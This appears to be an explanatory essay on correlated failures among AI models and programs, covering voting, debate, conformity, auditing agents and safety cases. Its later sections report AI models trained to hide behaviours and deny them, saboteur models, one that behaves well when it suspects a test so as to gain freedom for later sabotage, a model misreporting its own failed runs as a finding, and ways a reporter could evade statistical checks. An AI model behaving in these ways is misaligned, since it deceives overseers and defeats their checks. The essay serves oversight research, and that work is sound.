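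Voting still reduced the average number of inputs that caused a failure, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on only about 0.3 inputs on average, because only about 115 inputs would have made more than one program fail, nearly always just two, and few groups of three contain any given pair.

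*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall on 224 contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

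Variety can also come from people, who are less like a language model than another model is. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by 14 language models with programs that people had submitted to a contest website before such models were common. Programs were paired, and a pair failed only if both programs failed, as in a safety system that shuts down when either program detects danger. The table shows how many times less often a pair failed than a single program did.

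| Task and average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 |
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 |

Pairing one human program with one model program worked best in almost all the comparisons. Human and model programs often had trouble with different inputs. On about three quarters of the tests for 3n+1, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%. If failures had been independent, the ratios in the two rows would have been 100,000 and 10,000. Even the mixed pairs fell short of these ratios, by a wide margin in the first row. In a few other groups of 3n+1 programs, the mixed pairs did better than independence would predict.

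Raising the temperature made two model-written programs less likely to fail together on two of the three tasks, but it also reduced the number of working programs. It made no difference to the human–model pairs. The tasks were short contest problems whose solutions have long been online, so larger programs might give different results.

Almeida and colleagues also warn that including an unreliable program in a pair can make these ratios misleading. Suppose one program fails once in 100,000 runs and the other independently fails half the time. Their average failure rate is about 25% and the pair fails once in 200,000 runs, so the ratio is about 50,000. But adding the bad program only halved the good one's failure rate. Comparing the pair with its better member avoids this mistake.

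### Why agents should answer before they communicate

Once agents see one another's answers, their reports stop being separate evidence. If four agents copy a fifth, all five always agree, but their vote is no more accurate than the fifth agent's answer alone.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested debate by letting teams of five copies of one model see their teammates' answers and revise their own twice. The typical spread of the answers fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents settled on the same number for half or more of the questions. Yet the standard deviation of the item-level error was 2.64 powers of ten both before and after the debate. Anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become far more confident in answers that were hardly any better.

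Averaging and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% and used fifteen times the computation of a single answer. The exchange of views may not have caused any of the gain after the first round, because in a second set of runs, agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved by at least as much. A software fault had shown some agents a misread version of a teammate's answer. Excluding the affected teams did not change these results, but it did change the results for teams of different models, so the effect of debate in mixed teams remains unclear.

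Conformity also appears in larger groups. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which AI agents adopted the most popular opinion around them without being told to. This helped large groups coordinate. Two follow-up preprints suggest that the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. In one test, models that had solved a simple visual task on their own gave wrong answers when influenced by a majority.

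Interaction can also create a bias that the agents didn't have individually. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two agents, drawn at random from a group, each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five rounds. All the agents in a group use the same model.

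Groups sometimes strengthened a preference their members already had, sometimes developed one when their members had none, and sometimes reversed their members' preference. Given a choice between "her" and "his", individual agents from four models had nearly identical tendencies, yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his". Given "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". As groups grew larger, their choices became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement chose the same word.

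The game shows that testing a model alone may not reveal a group's bias, and that a bigger group can make this bias stronger. It does not measure how interaction affects accuracy, because these agents earned points for agreeing and neither word was correct.

Recording each agent's answer before any discussion takes almost no extra work. It preserves dissent that a debate might erase and gives the designer a baseline for checking whether the debate improved the answers. If the agents then share evidence, as in the forecasting system whose supervisor searches for new facts, the final answer can still use what they learned from one another.

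### When a weaker model is worth adding

A model from a different family usually makes less similar errors than another copy of the best model, but it may also make larger ones. The earlier formula for combining two forecasters shows how much larger they may be. If the better model's errors have standard deviation σ₁ and the other's σ₂, with a correlation of r and no overall bias, an equal-weight average beats the better model alone as long as

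σ₂/σ₁ < √(r² + 3) − r

Weights that suit the two models relax the limit. The weaker model then deserves a positive weight as long as σ₂/σ₁ is below 1/r.

| Error correlation | Largest extra error with equal weights | Largest extra error with the best positive weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | no limit |
| 0.3 | 46% | 233% |
| 0.6 | 23% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 11% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a plain average of two models is better than the first model alone only if the second's typical error is at most 23% larger than the first's. Near that limit the gain is tiny. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a correlation close to 0.6 between single estimates from different models. Better weights can make use of weaker models, as Douven's fitted weights for forecasters suggest, but the designer has to learn them from checked items.

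This helps explain why accuracy mattered most in the Fermi experiment. Among mixtures of five models, the team's error followed the members' average error almost exactly (a correlation of 0.98) and had almost no relation to how strongly the members' errors were correlated (−0.10). The models differed so much in accuracy that any advantage from a more independent group was small in comparison.

Adding weaker models is riskier with majority votes, because two of them can overrule the best model. Suppose the best model is wrong on 10% of items and two others are each wrong on 20%. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 7.2%, so the weaker models help. If each pair has an error correlation of 0.5, the best model and either weaker model are both wrong on 8% of items, and the two weaker models are both wrong on 12%. The majority is then wrong on at least 12% of items, so the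 best model does better alone.

Kim therefore recommends measuring each model's accuracy first and then looking for complementary errors among models of similar ability. The designer should then test the chosen pool on new items against the single model that did best on earlier items. Beating the average member is much easier. Nearly all of the 4,928 Fermi mixtures beat the average of their members' own teams, but only 4% beat their best member's team.

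## Pooled reports in oversight and other working systems

An average or a vote relies on most reports being roughly right. In an investigation, one report can be enough if it contains evidence that others can check. Anthropic relied on this when it built agents that search a model for hidden goals and other unwanted behaviour.

### Combining the findings of many investigators

An outer agent that combined many parallel investigations raised the success rate in Anthropic's hidden-goal test from 13% to 42%. Each investigator could chat with the target model, search its training data and examine its internal workings.

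If each investigator succeeds only 13% of the time, a majority of them will almost never be right. The combined system needs only one investigator to find the goal and the outer agent to recognise the finding. Such a finding is easy to test. In one example, the internal evidence suggested that the target model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then checked whether it did.

If the investigators succeeded independently and the outer agent never overlooked a correct finding, a team of N investigators would succeed with probability 1 − 0.87ᴺ, which is 43% for four investigators and 75% for ten. If a team of more than four succeeds only 42% of the time, then its investigators must share some failures or the outer agent must overlook some correct findings. The rates may also be too high for other models, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

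Another of Anthropic's agents writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so they are mostly item-level errors that more runs would not remove.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of failure on a larger scale. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. They ran an investigator agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent made up to ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. By this generous standard, an agent that could only chat succeeded about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised this to more than 50%.

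The chat-only agent never discovered that one model subtly argued against AI regulation. With a tool for interpreting the model's internal activations, the agent discovered this in 88% of runs. Another model gave enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so an investigator who never posed as an Anthropic researcher could not see the behavior. A tool that made the model write its own user messages solved this, because the model began some of them by stating that the user worked at Anthropic. In both cases, a new source of evidence revealed a behavior that repeated runs had all missed.

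Agents with better evidence still sometimes failed to identify the hidden behaviour. They often used an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation, and some saw the behaviour without recognising it as what they were looking for. An outer agent built on the same model might overlook the same clue in their reports.

### When the summary loses the evidence

An audit can also fail after an investigator has found the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. They tested the models with Petri, an Anthropic agent that runs a model through simulated situations and analyses the transcripts. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, a summary report on each model and average scores for various kinds of bad behaviour.

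The summaries and averages exposed only one of the three saboteurs. But Petri's notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, read the transcripts with the highest scores and identified all five models within two hours.

An average is a poor way to look for rare events. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest average 2. The 20 raise the overall average by less than 0.07, and ordinary differences between models can easily hide an increase that small. In this experiment, even the harmless models behaved badly more often than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that comparing the automated results alone with those for the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been enough to expose all three saboteurs.

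A designer can avoid this loss by passing on the most worrying transcripts along with the average. This works only if someone can tell a real warning from a false one. That was easy here because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and some stated their intentions outright in their reasoning.

### Agents that settle prediction markets

Before a prediction market can pay the winners, someone must decide whether the event happened. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested whether three language models could do this for 1,189 questions from the market Kalshi. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables. For each question, all three read the same set of up to ten search results.

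Each model answered 81% to 82% of questions correctly. A majority vote of three models with that accuracy and independent errors would be right about 91% of the time. The actual majority was right 82.9% of the time, answering only six more questions correctly than the best single model. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Giving more weight to confident answers raised accuracy to 83.4%, but this was not a statistically significant improvement over a plain majority.

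| Agents' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| Unanimous, lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% |

These figures imply that all three models were wrong on about 114 questions, compared with about 7 if their errors had been independent. No voting rule could have corrected the shared errors, which made up more than half of the majority's 203 mistakes.

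Some of the errors came from the shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the television show Saturday Night Live. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 share index would rise above a certain level. All ten sources were forecasts written before the period in question, and the models took the lack of any report of a rise as evidence that it hadn't happened.

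In other cases, the models had the evidence but misread it in the same way. Sources on a budget bill pointed to Medicaid cuts of about $825 billion, above the question's $800 billion threshold. All three models identified this but answered no, because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. Kota describes such cases but does not count them, so the share of errors due to missing evidence is unknown. Repeating the test with a separate search for each model would help measure it.

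Kota also tried a version in which the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Its accuracy was only 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models persuading the others. The counts of changed answers do not support this explanation. Models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, a net loss of two answers out of more than 3,500. Most of the seven-point drop must have been present before the models saw one another's answers. Kota used separate prompts for this version, which may have caused the drop.

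The votes were most useful for deciding which questions needed a person. Paying out automatically only when the models were unanimous and confident would have settled 47% of the questions, with about 12 errors. The cutoff for high confidence was the median confidence on these questions, so a new set might give a somewhat different result.

### Models that review their own work

Many working systems have a model check its own output or that of another copy. That output often needs checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. But some models favour their own output when they act as judges. A panel of copies of the model that produced the work would probably share that preference, and its votes would make weak work look well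 reviewed.

A model may prefer its own work because it misses the flaws, rather than out of favouritism. For example, a model that doesn't recognise clutter may put too much information in a chart and then overrate the chart for the same reason. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by showing the model equally flawed work from another author. If the model rates that work just as highly, the problem is its judgement of quality, and hiding the author's identity will not help.

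*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key result about the models' abilities. Ten reviewers who read only its report would have no sign of the mistake, but one who looked at the raw runs might notice that the answers had been cut off.

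### Random and systematic failures in safety arguments

Debate is a proposed method of oversight in which two AI agents argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater can point out the other's random slips, but if both are copies of one model and share a false belief, neither is likely to challenge it. Debate works best when the judge can check each step, as in arithmetic. Kota cites earlier work in which a debate between three agents raised accuracy on arithmetic from roughly 70% to 95%.

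The same distinction matters in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer has a model approve or block the actions of other agents, and the model misses 1% of harmful actions. If each run has an independent 1% chance of missing any harmful action, two runs will both miss one in 10,000 on average. If every run misses the same 1%, even a thousand runs will all miss one in 100. Anyone who discovers one of those actions can also use it again.

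Testing each action once gives a miss rate of 1% whether the misses are random or systematic. Testing each action several times distinguishes the two, because random misses will be spread over many actions and systematic ones will recur on the same few. A safety case that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards therefore needs evidence that they fail on different actions, not just that each one rarely fails.

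Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case argues that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it had both the stealth of the most capable humans and an awareness of its own situation, and that tests show Gemini lacks the required abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes that such stealth is necessary. One of its counterexamples is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any attempt at concealment.

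The outage also shows how identical systems can fail together. Instances of a language model with the same weights may do the same if one input misleads them all. The scale of deployment also matters. The external review notes that DeepMind's safety case does not say whether "internal deployment" extends to all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The six external reviewers pooled their reports sensibly. Each read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the team analysed it together. Like the auditing agents' findings, each concern came with reasons the others could check. But there was no list of the safety case's real flaws, so nobody can calculate how many all six missed.

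### When reporters have a reason to mislead

Every statistical correction depends on the bias staying constant or changing in a way the analyst can predict. Developers make a similar assumption when they rely on old safety tests. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level of capability it considers critical. According to the external review, DeepMind assumes in Gemini's documentation that if a model does not reach the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. The reviewers object that developers are actively trying to improve many of the abilities that would make this assumption false.

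A reporter with a reason to mislead may change its answers in response to the correction, whereas ordinary changes in a model's bias are unrelated to it. If the reporter knows that an analyst will subtract 8 points, it can add 8 more. It can also answer accurately whenever it expects a check. One of the saboteurs in the study by Treutlein and colleagues received an unauthorised request to release another model. It refused, which an analyst would have recorded as a correct response, but it had reasoned that if the request was a test, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later.

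Suppose 80% of a system's outputs are good, and a panel passes 95% of the good ones. It passes 10% of the bad ones when it recognises a check and 60% otherwise. In ordinary use, it will pass 88% of outputs. Correcting this figure with the error rates from the recognised checks gives an estimate of 92% good, and subtracting the average error on those checks gives 90%, so both corrections move the estimate further from the true 80%.

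A larger panel doesn't help if its members have the same reason to mislead. Copies of one model could all reach the same conclusion about when to be honest without communicating. Rules that give more weight to reporters who agree would then favour the copies over an honest dissenter.

The people who supply the evidence can also have a motive to mislead. In Kota's system, a trader who got a convincing false article into the search results could influence all three models. Kota notes that attacks on the systems that feed outside information to blockchain-based finance caused losses of more than $400 million in 2022. One such system, UMA, requires people to put up money when they assert an outcome and takes money from token holders who vote incorrectly in a dispute. These rules encourage honesty if an independent source can establish the truth, but they mainly encourage agreement if the vote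 itself decides what counts as correct.

A better defence is to choose the checked items at random after all the reports are in. Reporters then can't know which items will be checked and be honest only on those, and the measured error rates apply to the whole set. But random checks are unlikely to catch a reporter that misleads very rarely. If it misleads on 20 of 100,000 outputs, a random check of 300 has only a 6% chance of including any of them.

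### Errors that no one checks

Researchers measured the success rates of auditing agents using planted flaws, so they knew what there was to find. Anthropic warns that planted flaws may not be representative of flaws that arise naturally. In a real audit, finding nothing can mean that the model is sound or that every investigator missed the same flaw.

If an audit really catches 42% of flaws and raises no false alarms, a clean result would lower a model's chance of having a serious flaw only from 10% to 6%, for example. A second clean audit would lower it to 3.6% if it missed flaws independently of the first, but would leave it at 6% if it always missed the same ones. Auditors can test for this overlap by planting flaws and checking whether the second audit catches any that the first missed.

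Systems that send only doubtful cases to people have a similar blind spot. If Kalshi used Kota's rule, its staff would see the questions on which the models disagreed or lacked confidence, but not the 12 errors they made unanimously and confidently. A correction based on the staff's answers would also come from much harder questions than those settled automatically. To find these errors, the staff would have to check some of the 563 automatic decisions. A random sample of 100 would contain about two of the 12 errors on average, with a one-in-ten chance of containing none. A sample of 200 would almost certainly contain at least one.
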